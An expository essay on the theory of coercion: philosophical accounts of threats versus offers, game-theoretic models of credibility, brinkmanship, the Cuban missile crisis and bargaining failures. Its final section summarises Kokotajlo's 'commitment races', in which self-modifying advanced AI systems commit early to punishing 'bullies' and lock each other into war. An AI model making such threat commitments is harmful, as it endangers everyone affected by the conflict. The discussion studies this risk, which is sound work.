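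The predicted baseline also has problems. In another of Nozick's examples, an addict's regular dealer says he will no longer sell drugs for $20 and will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict expected to buy drugs as usual, so the proposal makes him worse off if he refuses. A stranger who makes the same proposal after the dealer's arrest does not make the addict worse off. But if the dealer is making a threat because the addict can no longer buy at $20, then a shopkeeper who raises prices is also making a threat. According to *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on his work, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the shopkeeper was just making a worse offer. He suggested comparing a proposal with what would happen if the person making it did not intervene at all.

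### Mixed proposals and coercive offers

The philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" for a proposal that combines a threat with an offer. He classified proposals by ranking three outcomes for the target: complying, refusing, and what would happen with no proposal. In a threat, both complying and refusing are worse than no proposal. In an offer, complying is better than no proposal and refusing is the same. In a throffer, complying is better and refusing is worse.

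*Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) showed that Steiner's rankings misclassify some proposals. If someone offers you a handful of beans for your cow, that is an offer even though you would rather refuse. If he says he will kill you unless you accept, he has added a threat to his offer. But you might think both the swap and death worse than never having met him, and under Steiner's rankings his proposal would then be a pure threat.

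Stevens's remedy was to compare each of the target's options separately with what it would have been worth without the proposal. An offer improves one option and a threat worsens one, and both leave the other option unchanged. A throffer improves one and worsens the other.

Alice's threat to damage Bob's property raises his cost of refusing from nothing to $100, while giving her $40 costs him $40 with or without the proposal, so the proposal is a threat. In the flood case, refusing costs Bob $100 either way. If he gave Alice $40 without a deal, he would lose $140, because the water would still come in. Her proposal cuts that loss to $40, so it is an offer. If Alice also said she would dig a channel that raised the flood damage to $150 if he refused, the proposal would become a throffer.

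Stevens conceded that his method classifies any price rise by a monopolist as a throffer, and he thought Frankfurt's verdict on such cases better. But Frankfurt compares the proposal with what would happen if the proposer did not intervene, and this goes wrong when the proposer threatens to withhold something. Suppose a parent tells a child that there will be no pocket money if the misbehaviour continues. Without the parent's intervention the child would get no pocket money, so Frankfurt's comparison classifies the parent's threat as an offer.

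Frankfurt replied that withholding a benefit amounts to a threat if the target depends on the proposer for it, needs it, and faces an unfair demand in return. Stevens agreed that the target must depend on the proposer but rejected the other two conditions. A debtor who refuses to repay a million dollars unless the creditor does him a favour is making a threat, even if the creditor is rich enough not to need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop or lose her job is also making a threat, even though the demand isn't unfair.

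Stevens classified the slave owner's proposal as only an offer, though he read Nozick as calling it both an offer and a threat. He still thought it coercive, and used two robberies to argue that offers can coerce. In the first, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and demands her money or her life. In the second, he first says that he is going to kill her and makes the same demand only some time later. By then she expects to die, so the demand improves her prospects and counts as an offer. Yet nobody would excuse the second highwayman on the grounds that he had only increased her options. Stevens reasoned that if threats coerced and offers did not, the two robberies would differ morally, which they do not.

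The example is less decisive than it looks. The traveller's prospects are bad only because the highwayman has told her that he will kill her. If his two statements count as one proposal, the baseline is her situation before he drew the gun, and he has made a threat in two parts. The slave owner, too, offers relief from beatings that he himself inflicts.

Philosophers who accept that offers can be coercive disagree about whether the proposer must be responsible for the target's plight in this way. Kiener reports that David Zimmerman thought an offer was coercive only if the proposer was keeping the target from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while stopping the worker from looking for others. Joel Feinberg rejected this requirement, using the example of a millionaire who will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, on condition that she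 sleeps with him. The millionaire neither caused the illness nor stopped anyone else from helping. If this offer is coercive, as Feinberg held, coercion does not require a threat, even when the highwayman's two statements count as a threat.

### Four tests

The accounts so far mix questions about what happens to the target with questions about why the proposer acts. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most work since Nozick has concentrated on the person coerced and therefore needs a baseline. Four tests separate the two kinds of question. Each is a yes-or-no question about X, which is what the proposer says it will do if the target refuses, and a yes points to a threat.

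- **Cost:** Would carrying out X leave the proposer worse off than if it had never made the proposal?
- **Unresponsive target:** Suppose the proposer had known from the start that the target would refuse whatever anyone did. Would it then have left X undone?
- **Purpose:** Suppose X did not lower the target's payoff, but was otherwise the same. Would the proposer lose its reason for choosing X?
- **Entitlement:** Would X deprive the target of something it is entitled to?

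For Alice's original threat, the answer to all four questions is yes. Doing the damage costs her $10, she would not bother if she knew that Bob never paid, the damage is useless to her unless it hurts him, and he has a right to his property.

The following cases are less uniform. In each, some details have to be fixed before the tests give an answer.

A man has letters that would embarrass both him and the woman who wrote them. He will publish them unless she buys them back, though no newspaper would pay for them. A bank will repossess a house unless the borrower makes up the missed mortgage payments, and selling the house would recover most of the loan. A passer-by will save a drowning child only if the child's parent, who cannot swim, pays him $1,000. A company will build a road through someone's home because that is the shortest route, unless the owner pays for a detour. A union will call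 a strike unless the employer raises wages.

| Case | Cost | Unresponsive target | Purpose | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compromising letters** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she has a right to privacy |
| **Repossession** | No | No | No | No, if the loan was fair |
| **Drowning child** | Depends on the rescuer | Depends on the rescuer | Depends on the rescuer | Yes, if there is a duty to rescue |
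| **Road through a home** | No | No | No | Yes, unless the company has a right to build there |
| **Strike** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the workers are free to stop work |

The case of the letters is closest to Alice's threat. Publishing them would embarrass the man, and he would gain nothing from it except pressure on the woman. The bank, by contrast, wants the house for its resale value and would take it even if the borrower were glad to leave. In Schiller's terms, the mortgage contract made repossession part of the game from the beginning, so the bank's letter is a warning.

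The examples of the company and the union show most clearly that whether someone is making a threat is separate from whether they are entitled to make it. The company takes the shorter route to save money and would do so even if the home were empty, but the owner still loses her home. The strikers give up their wages to put pressure on an employer, and would stay at work if they knew that no strike could change its position. They are making a threat in Schelling's sense, though they may have every right to make it.

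In the drowning child case, every test except entitlement depends on the rescuer's character. Suppose the rescue would ruin $50 worth of clothes. If the passer-by cares more about the child's life than about the clothes, he would have jumped in without payment. He is holding back only because the parent is frightened enough to pay, and he would lose something he cares about if the child drowned. All three tests about the proposer then classify his demand as a threat. If he cares less about the child than about his clothes, he would have walked on anyway, so the same tests classify his demand as an offer, even though he is more callous.

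### Where the tests come apart

The cost, unresponsive-target and purpose tests agree in all five cases as described, but they can disagree if the cases change slightly. Suppose Alice is spiteful and gains $5 by punishing Bob's refusal. The harm costs her nothing overall, and she would make the demand even if she knew he would never pay, for the pleasure of punishing him. She therefore gets a no on the first two tests but a yes on the purpose test, since she enjoys the damage only because it hurts him.

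The cost test and the unresponsive-target test give different results for the sandbags. Alice would have paid the $10 fee if she had driven straight to the dump, so dumping the sandbags after Bob refuses leaves her no worse off than if she had never approached him. The cost test therefore doesn't count her plan to dump them as a threat. But if she had known that nothing would get Bob to pay, she would have done best to leave him the sandbags for free and save the fee. Her plan makes sense only as a way of getting him to pay, so it is a threat under the unresponsive-target test. Hard bargaining often has this structure, because a seller who would rather sell cheaply than not at all may still announce that the price is final.

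A blackmail proposal can change category even though nothing changes for the victim. Suppose a newspaper offers good money for the letters. If the woman refused, the man would then sell them to the newspaper however she felt about publication, so the answer to all three tests about the proposer is no. He is like any owner with two possible buyers, but the woman still loses her privacy. If the letters reveal a crime, she may have no right to keep them secret, and the entitlement test then doesn't classify the proposal as a threat. Stevens used this kind of case against Nozick's moral baseline. We call the blackmailer's proposal a threat whether exposing the secret would be wrong or would be a citizen's duty.

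Some defenders of a moral account accept this point but add, as Kiener explains, that a proposal can be illegitimate because it links a permissible act to an unrelated demand. For example, reporting a criminal is permissible, but using the prospect of a report to make him enrol in a clinical trial is not. This condition lets the account cover blackmail, but it requires a further judgement about which demands properly go with which acts.

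Whether the bank loses by repossessing the house also depends on when the comparison starts. Once the borrower has stopped paying, the bank loses nothing by repossessing. But it may lose a good deal compared with never having lent the money, and it would not have made the loan if it had known that the borrower would ignore all incentives.

Armstrong and Richard Kennaway disagreed about whether a negotiation has an objective baseline in the discussion of *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013). Armstrong wanted to design decision procedures that could resist blackmail and still negotiate. Kennaway replied that the baseline is simply the state of things before the negotiation, which both sides know. In his view, a blackmailer removes that state as an option, while a shopkeeper leaves it available and adds another. Armstrong answered that people with a long history together seldom agree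 about what the baseline was. He also imagined a baron who stops his property from going to charity just in time to offer it to a collector. The baron owns the object, but he has changed what was about to happen to it.

Kennaway's answer works well for strangers who meet once, but it is less useful for a tax authority, a marriage or a long trade dispute, where every proposal follows earlier ones. Armstrong's own example was the difference between paying taxes so that the police will protect your shop and paying them so that the police will not smash it up.

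Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI and decision theory, offered a version of the unresponsive-target test in the same discussion. If publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he would not publish them in a world where the victim ignored such threats. This test doesn't depend on what the victim was owed or expected, but it still needs some account of what the blackmailer would otherwise have done.

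### Changing one's own preferences

A target that refuses threats as a rule needs a way to recognise them, and a proposer who knows the test can try to evade it. Suppose Bob pays only when the harm would benefit Alice, because he treats such proposals as warnings about what she will do anyway. For $1, Alice can change her preferences so that she gets $15 worth of pleasure from harming anyone who refuses her. If Bob then refuses and she does the damage, she gains $4 by her new preferences, which is the $15 of pleasure minus the $10 cost of the damage and the $1 cost of the change. She now has a motive to harm him rather than a commitment to do so, and the cost test and the unresponsive-target test no longer detect a threat. Bob's rule has therefore given Alice a reason to become spiteful.

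We can answer this by applying the tests to the agent that made the change, using the preferences it had at the time. The original Alice took no pleasure in Bob's losses, so carrying out the harm would cost her $11, including the dollar she spent on the change. If she had known that Bob would never pay, she would have kept her dollar and left him alone. Under both tests, the change itself is therefore a threat, and her later, sincere wish to hurt him is the means of carrying it out. The tests need to use her original preferences because otherwise she could justify the change by the pleasure it was going to give her.

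Looking back in this way also deals with the highwayman who first announces that he will kill the traveller, and with the baron who intercepts a gift to charity. In both cases, the comparison should begin before the proposer's first move intended to influence the target. The same applies to an employer who hires a vindictive negotiator. The negotiator may enjoy punishing refusals, but the employer chose her because other people would give in.

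The reply requires knowledge that a target may not have, since Bob cannot easily tell whether Alice acquired her spite on purpose, grew up with it or is only pretending. Schiller points out that merely appearing sadistic or irrational is a strategy for making threats, and cites Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", the idea that North Vietnam would negotiate if it believed he might do anything to end the war. Motives can also be mixed, as when voters elect a belligerent leader partly for his tax policy. And if Alice has always been spiteful, there is no earlier version of her without the spite to look back to.

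Classifying Alice's demand correctly does not protect Bob once she has changed, because the new Alice will do the damage if he refuses. As with a binding commitment, refusing can save him only if Alice expected it before she changed. Whether he can protect himself is therefore a question about policies of refusing to give in, not about how to classify her demand.

### Prediction and moral judgement

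The unresponsive-target test is the best one for predicting how proposers will behave. A yes answer means that the proposer's only reason to do X is the response it hopes for, so it has less reason to approach a target that reliably refuses. If the answer is no, X will probably happen even if Bob always refuses, and he should treat it as he would a flood. The prediction has to cover everyone whose response matters. If Alice would punish Bob to frighten Carol, she may harm him even when she knows that he will never pay, and the test will detect that motive only if we assume that Carol is unresponsive too.

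The cost test is a convenient substitute because observers can often estimate costs more easily than intentions. It is less reliable when a proposer has made preparations that cost little or is driving a hard bargain. The purpose test helps to identify proposers who would lose interest in an act if it stopped hurting the target. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr would count this as coercive. Under the purpose test, the proposal is an ordinary trade if Smith simply likes television, but a threat if he switched the set on because it annoyed Jones.

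The entitlement test is usually the relevant one for moral judgement, where the question is whether the proposer wronged the target, but it cannot by itself decide whether coercion took place. Kiener notes that many people think a police officer coerces a gunman by saying "drop the gun or I will shoot", although the officer may be entitled to shoot. Accounts of coercion that leave morality out are consistent with this view, but they need a separate explanation of why only some pressure excuses wrongdoing or invalidates consent.

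The standard can also depend on the purpose of the judgement. A threat to break someone's windows unless he kills a stranger wrongs him, but it would hardly excuse the killing. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer therefore thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. An employer predicting whether a strike would end if it refused to raise wages needs to know what the workers would do if they had no hope of a concession. A court deciding whether a wage agreement resulting from the strike is binding needs to know whether the workers had a right to stop work.

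## When a threat is believed, refused or carried out

When Bob answers Alice's demand, he usually has to guess what she would do if he refused. Alice has to guess too, because she must decide whether to commit herself before she knows whether he will comply. Suppose that nobody else is watching and that neither expects to meet the other again, so they can ignore their reputations.

### How likely the harm has to be

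Let *p* be the probability Bob assigns to Alice doing the damage if he refuses. Paying costs him $40 and refusing costs him 100*p* dollars on average, so he should pay if *p* is above 40/100, or 0.4, which is the critical risk. In Ellsberg's game, the critical risk is always the demand divided by the harm. Bob should therefore pay $10 if he thinks the chance of damage is more than 10 percent, but $90 only if he thinks it is more than 90 percent. If he dislikes gambling, he would pay at somewhat lower probabilities.

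If *q* is the probability that Bob will pay, Alice gains 40*q* − 10(1 − *q*) dollars on average by binding herself. This is positive when *q* is above 0.2, so she can profit on average from a threat that she expects to fail three times out of four.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on how to make extortion less attractive, expresses the same quantities as ratios. Alice gains $40 if Bob pays and loses $10 if she punishes him for refusing, a ratio of 4, so she profits on average if the probability that he pays is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Paying costs Bob $40, and being punished for refusing would cost him $60 more than paying, a ratio of 2/3, so he does better to pay if the probability of punishment is above (2/3)/(1 + 2/3), or 0.4. The essay's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the threatener's ratio is above 1 and the target's is below 1. This means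 that Alice should profit on average even if Bob is slightly more likely to refuse than to pay, and Bob should do better to pay even if she is slightly more likely to relent than to punish him.

The essay also requires that the threat hurt the target more than the threatener, although it concedes that nothing fundamental seems to rule out a threat that doesn't. Schelling rejected this comparison of harms in arguing against Luce and Raiffa, and it appears in neither calculation.

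If Alice makes a bigger threat, Bob needs less convincing, but she loses more if he refuses. Suppose she could do $200 of damage at a cost of $20. Bob's critical risk would fall from 40 percent to 20 percent, but Alice's loss if he refused would double, so she would need him to pay with a probability above 20/60, or about 33 percent, instead of 20 percent. The essay leaves open how a threatener should choose the size of a threat.

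Potential victims can try to change the same quantities. If a court would fine Alice $30 for doing the damage, carrying out the threat would cost her $40 in all, and she would need Bob to pay more than half the time. Bob could also put his wealth into something he cannot hand over. The essay's example is a doctorate, which a threatener with the right button might be able to erase but could not take for herself.

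### How threateners make themselves believed

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible. A threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. He added that a threatener might actually be irrational, and gave Hitler as the example.

A forfeit has to cost the threatener more than carrying out the threat would. Alice could give a neighbour $15 to keep if Bob refused and Alice did nothing. She would then do the damage if Bob refused, but a forfeit of $5 would not be enough.

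Agents often bind themselves by destroying an alternative. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an enemy who expected it to run can see that it has to fight. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine to deter an attack. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left the defenders a way out. In the 1950s the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been very difficult, so they would have had to fight if attacked, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them.

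Threateners can also give the decision to someone who will not hesitate to carry out the threat. Schelling described proposals to put nuclear weapons at the disposal of German troops, on the theory that Soviet leaders would expect Germans to be less reluctant than Americans to use them. Alice could pay a contractor in advance to do the damage if Bob refuses to pay, and then leave town without a telephone so that she could not call it off, even if Bob persuaded her to. But the contractor must still be able to find out whether Bob has paid, or Bob will expect the damage in any case and keep his money.

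Poor communication can protect a target too, because a threatener who realises that the target can't understand or act on a threat may not bother to make one. Schelling recalled British and American diplomats trying to explain to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, what would happen to his country if he remained obstinate about its oil. He wept, and the diplomats could not tell whether he understood them.

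Schelling took an example of apparent irrationality from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks past the police every day with a bomb in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would use it, and he explains that his safety depends on that belief more than on the bomb. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Schelling doubted that the American government could rely on such performances, because it also had to look responsible. But he noted that even a responsible government cannot guarantee that it will stay moderate in every crisis.

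*Credible Threats* (2025) objects that Schelling's line of work assumes threateners can commit to carrying out their threats, and tries to explain that ability by anger. The paper draws on a psychological theory in which people become frustrated, and then aggressive, when something blocks their goals and they get less than they expected. Suppose, for example, that each dollar of disappointment makes hurting Bob worth 30 cents to Alice. If she was counting on his $40 and he refuses, hurting him is worth $12 to her and costs $10, so she does it. If she expected him to refuse, she isn't disappointed and doesn't hurt him.

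Bob then has to consider what Alice expects as well as what she would gain or lose. If he thinks she expects to get the money, he should pay, which confirms her expectation. If he thinks she expects not to get it, he can safely refuse, which also confirms her expectation. *Credible Threats* points out that the usual test for an empty threat ignores the threatener's beliefs, so backward induction on fixed payoffs cannot distinguish the two situations.

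### Risk as a threat

Alice can threaten Bob with a chance of harm instead of certain harm. Suppose she sets up a machine that will do the damage with a probability of 41 percent if he refuses and will do nothing if he pays. Refusing now costs Bob $41 on average and paying costs him $40, so he pays. If he refuses anyway, Alice loses $4.10 on average instead of $10. She therefore profits on average from setting up the machine if the probability that he pays is above 4.10/44.10, or about 9 percent. For the certain threat, that probability has to be above 20 percent.

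Threatening with a risk in this way is called brinkmanship. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) explains why a threatener might do this. The target may refuse, or the harm may happen by accident even if the target complies, so the threatener has a reason to use the smallest threat that will work. If a threat is too large, the threatener can reduce it by making the harm uncertain.

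Alice has to control the size of the risk but not the outcome, which Dixit and colleagues call a "deliberate and controlled loss of control". If she promised to toss a coin and do the damage herself if it landed heads, she would still prefer to save $10 after seeing heads, and Bob would know it. Dixit and colleagues quote Schelling's comparison with climbers at the edge of a cliff, where no climber can credibly promise to jump, but "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink".

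The risk also has to be high enough to persuade the target to give in and low enough for the threat to be worth making. Suppose Alice thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Bob will give in. She then expects to receive $4 and, with a risk of *r*, to lose 0.9 × 10*r*, or 9*r* dollars. She expects a net gain only if *r* is below about 44 percent, while Bob has no reason to pay unless it is above 40 percent. If Alice cannot set the machine accurately, the risk might easily fall outside this range.

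Dixit and colleagues apply these ideas to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. A threat by President Kennedy to deliberately start a nuclear war if the missiles stayed would have been hard to believe. He instead ordered a naval blockade, which was unlikely to start a war at once, but he did not fully control what would follow. The US Navy mostly kept to its standard procedures, although the defense secretary had told it to act more gently. On 27 October, officers on a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but one of the three who had to agree refused.

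People close to the crisis disagreed greatly about the danger. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 percent, though others later said he had put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg, a junior member of one of the working groups, put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He reasoned that American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down, and learned only later how far the leaders had been losing control of events.

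Dixit and colleagues modeled the crisis as a game with thirteen steps, one for each day. On each day, both sides decide whether to concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that rises from 1 percent on 16 October to 75 percent on 27 October and 100 percent on 28 October. A side gains 1 if it wins and loses 1 if it concedes. Each side knows how much it would lose in a disaster, but the other side knows only that the loss is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Each side therefore has a one in ten chance of being unwilling ever to concede, because it would lose less from disaster than from conceding.

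The sides that fear disaster most concede early, so those that remain are increasingly stubborn. By 27 October each side has only a 21 percent chance of conceding that day, and the total probability of disaster over the thirteen days is 58 percent. This figure depends on numbers that Dixit and colleagues call guesses, so it doesn't measure how close the world came to war, although they report that changing the maximum loss from disaster to 5 or 20 made no substantial difference. The model explains that this kind of contest is so dangerous because each side learns how stubborn the other is only by watching it hold out, and the risk accumulates in the meantime.

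### Dividing a threat into steps

Alice's machine still requires commitment, because she would switch it off after a refusal if she could. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, asked what a threatener could extract without any power to commit. In their model, a victim chooses at every moment how much to pay an aggressor, and the aggressor chooses either peace or a war that ends the game.

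If war is the aggressor's only weapon and would hurt both sides, the victim pays nothing in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the aggressor would never choose to start the war. This extends the original result for Alice and Bob to a game with no fixed end. Schwarz and Sonin proved that the outcome can change if the aggressor can take a visible action that starts a war with a probability of less than one, like a gangster who fires over somebody's head. The victim may then pay at any steady rate below its loss from war, and the aggressor never has to take the action.

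The same reasoning applies to a threat that comes in small pieces, and it is easiest to follow with the numbers of the running example divided by ten. Suppose Alice and Bob will be neighbours indefinitely. In any week, she can do $10 of damage to his property at a cost of $1 to herself, and she demands $4 a week. They have the following strategies:

- Bob pays every week, unless Alice has ever let a missed payment go unpunished, in which case he never pays again.
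- Alice does $10 of damage whenever Bob misses a payment, and otherwise leaves him alone. Once he has stopped paying for good, she gives up.

If Bob misses a payment, he saves $4 and suffers $10 of damage, so he does better to pay. If Alice doesn't punish him for missing one, she saves $1 and loses $4 a week from then on, so she does better to punish him, even though nothing commits her to it. In the original game, harming him after a refusal gained her nothing, but here it protects all future payments.

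Alice's threat works only if she always has future payments to protect. If she could do the damage only ten times, she would have no later payments to protect on the tenth occasion and would not carry out the threat. Bob would therefore not pay to avoid the tenth round of damage, so Alice would have nothing to protect on the ninth, and so on back to the first. Schwarz and Sonin note that the victim pays nothing if the harm is possible only a finite number of times. Dividing a fixed $100 of damage into ten equal parts would therefore not help Alice, but she could avoid having a last part by always doing half of the remaining damage.

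The version with a risk of war requires that the payments the aggressor can expect if war does not break out outweigh its expected loss if war does. Schwarz and Sonin also assume that both sides care only about average payoffs, that each sees everything the other has done, and that paying does not make the aggressor stronger. Even then, the theorem shows only that extortion is possible. It is also an equilibrium for Bob to refuse every week and Alice to do nothing, because neither would gain by being the only one to change strategy. In other equilibria, the victim occasionally stops paying, and the aggressor takes the risky action each time before payments resume.

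Schwarz and Sonin illustrate divisible threats with the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who had secret letters about a plan by Louis XV to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries, and the French court found the demand ridiculous. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments of the letters and vague hints, and France granted both requests. Threats of further small leaks were believable because each would do d'Eon little harm, and d'Eon still had most of the letters to threaten with.

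The result may explain why a huge but indivisible weapon can bring little bargaining power. Schwarz and Sonin quote Henry Kissinger, who was surprised in 1957 that the United States had never turned its nuclear superiority into a political advantage. In their view, an air force that could do comparable damage with ordinary bombs might extract more, because it could inflict the damage a little at a time. Likewise, a manager who can impose small penalties can demand more than the minimum effort that makes a worker worth keeping, which is all a manager can demand if the only sanction is dismissal.

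### Why threats are carried out although both sides lose

In most of the games so far, a threat that is good enough to work never has to be carried out, because Alice and Bob both know how much the threatened damage would hurt Bob. The outcome is different if only Bob knows this.

Suppose his loss could be anything from $0 to $200, with every amount equally likely. It is still $100 on average, and the damage still costs Alice $10. She names a demand of *D* dollars and visibly binds herself to do the damage if he refuses. Bob pays if his loss would be greater than *D*, which has a probability of (200 − *D*)/200. He refuses with a probability of *D*/200. Alice's average gain is therefore

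*D*(200 − *D*)/200 − 10*D*/200 = (190*D* − *D*²)/200.

This is greatest when *D* is 95. The table shows what happens at that demand and at some others.

| Alice's demand | Bob pays | Alice does the damage | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 80% | 20% | $30.00 |
| $70 | 65% | 35% | $42.00 |
| **$95** | **52.5%** | **47.5%** | **$45.13** |
| $120 | 40% | 60% | $42.00 |
| $150 | 25% | 75% | $30.00 |

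With her best demand, $95, Alice does the damage almost half the time, even though neither she nor Bob has made a mistake. She could cut the risk to 20 percent by asking for $40, but she would give up too much money from the Bobs who would have paid $95. The Bobs who refuse are those with the least to lose, $47.50 on average. When one refuses, he and Alice together lose an average of $57.50 that neither recovers.

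Powell (2006) describes the same choice for a state that makes an offer to avoid a war. The more it offers, the more likely the other side is to accept, but the less it keeps. He calls this a risk-return trade-off. Alice faces the same trade-off with a demand instead of an offer, since a higher demand brings her more if Bob accepts but makes him more likely to refuse.

If Alice knew Bob's loss, she could ask for slightly less than that amount each time, collect nearly $100 on average and never do any damage. Bob can't solve the problem by telling her his loss, because he would claim that it was $20 even if it was $150. Alice therefore has no reason to believe him when he says $20, even if he is telling the truth.

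Alice and Bob could also both gain by talking again after he refuses. Alice would then know that his loss was below $95, and she would do better to make a new demand for $42.50 than to do the damage at once. But if Bob foresaw this, he would refuse the first demand even if he stood to lose $150, and wait for the lower one. To make the first demand effective, Alice has to rule out a second, which commits her to doing pointless damage if Bob refuses.

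Brinkmanship doesn't help her here. When Bob was known to lose $100, the 41 percent risk was just enough to persuade him. If his loss is unknown and she demands $40, he pays only if he would lose more than about $97.56, so the chance that he pays falls from 80 percent to 51 percent. The damage follows 41 percent of refusals, or 20 percent of all cases, the same as with the certain threat. Her average gain falls from $30 to about $18.50. The exact match in damage depends on Bob's possible losses being evenly spread, but a weaker threat will generally provoke more refusals whenever the threatener is unsure what the target can bear.

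James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) examines a similar question about states. Wars are costly, so the two sides should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational states sometimes don't. One is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. They know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and they gain by exaggerating both, as Bob gains by pretending that the damage wouldn't hurt him much.

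The other mechanism is that states may be unable to commit to a settlement. This can matter even if they know everything about each other. Suppose Alice would gain $5 from doing the damage whether Bob had paid or not. A single payment of $40 would not protect him, because she would still gain $5 by doing the damage the next day. Small weekly payments that continued only while she held back could protect him, because she would lose the later payments if she did the damage. Schwarz and Sonin found that such a stream of payments can always keep the peace if both sides care only about average payoffs, even if each payment makes the aggressor stronger. They mention medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions.

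Peace can become impossible if both sides are risk-averse and every payment shifts the balance of power. The aggressor's demands then rise as it grows stronger, and larger payments become increasingly painful for the victim. In a numerical example by Schwarz and Sonin, the payments needed to prevent war grow without limit, so the victim would rather stop paying and face the war immediately. They use this reasoning to explain why rulers facing a revolution often refuse even modest concessions.

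The political scientist Todd Sechser included the fear of future demands in a bargaining theory of coercion between states. A target may resist even a small demand because giving in could invite another. In principle, the threatener can allow for this by asking for less. In the running example, if Bob thought that paying would expose him to another $70 of demands, a $40 demand would cost him $110 in total, and he would prefer the $100 of damage. Alice would have to ask for less than $30. If she underestimated his fear, she would ask for too much, he would refuse, and she would have to do the damage. The same would happen if she overestimated how much the damage would hurt him.

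### When both sides try to commit first

Bob may also be able to commit to refusing. This protects him if Alice sees his commitment before she makes her own, but if both commit without knowing what the other has done, he refuses and she carries out her threat. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline on rational explanations of conflict, lists commitment in bargaining among its topics.

The conflict is easiest to see when both sides want something from each other. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and either can commit to taking $70. If neither commits, they split the money evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining $30. If both commit, their demands add up to more than $100 and they get nothing.

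| | Bob stays flexible | Bob commits to $70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | (50, 50) | (30, 70) |
| **Alice commits to $70** | (70, 30) | (0, 0) |

This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player wants to be the only one who commits. If Alice sees that Bob has already committed, her best choice is to accept $30, so two rational players who moved in turn would never end up with nothing.

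In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published a model in which bargainers may end up with nothing because they cannot be sure that their commitments will hold. Each tries to commit to a demand, then privately learns the penalty for backing down, and then decides whether to stand firm. For a simple version using the numbers above, suppose each attempt to commit has a 30 percent chance of holding and otherwise collapses without penalty, and each player must choose whether to try without seeing the other's choice.

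If Bob doesn't try to commit, Alice gets $56 on average by trying and $50 by staying flexible. If he does try, she gets $45.50 by trying and $44 by staying flexible. So she should try to commit in either case, and so should he. When both try, they each get $45.50 on average, instead of the $50 they would get if neither did, and 9 percent of the time both commitments hold and they lose the whole $100. This happens even though both know the odds from the start and neither has misjudged the other.

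When an attempt to commit has more than a 40 percent chance of holding, a player who expects the other to try does better to stay flexible, because both commitments would be too likely to hold and cause a conflict. When commitments are less reliable, both players may try to commit, which can lead to a conflict that one of them would otherwise have avoided.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists would hurry to commit before thinking properly about what to commit to. By consequentialists he meant agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others if it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake. He therefore described them as both bullies and cowards. Among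 consequentialists, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

His main concern was advanced AI systems that might modify their own code. In one of his examples, two such systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, and each treats any demand above what its own formula allows as bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into a war. Both would have done better to learn more before committing, but each had a reason to commit early, to influence others who were still learning about it.

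Kokotajlo argues that an agent can gain from a commitment before others can see it, against the objection that commitments have to be observed. In this argument, "first" and "later" need not refer to clock time, because the order depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses. If Bob can predict Alice's commitment by studying how she reasons, it can influence him before she announces it, and perhaps before she makes it.

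Bob could avoid studying Alice until he has made his own commitment. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), originally relied on this idea. Within days its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw and that commitment races might remain a serious problem. Not studying Alice protects Bob from being the one who yields, but if she also commits without studying him, they both get nothing in the game above.

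Another way out is to make commitments conditional on the other side's. Bob could commit to splitting the $100 evenly with anyone willing, and to refusing any deal with someone who insists on more than half. If Alice learns this before she commits, she does best to take $50. If she has already committed to demanding $70, they both get nothing, so a conditional commitment also has to reach the other side in time. Bob could make an exception for people who committed before they could have known about his rule, but that would give Alice a reason to commit early and avoid learning about it.

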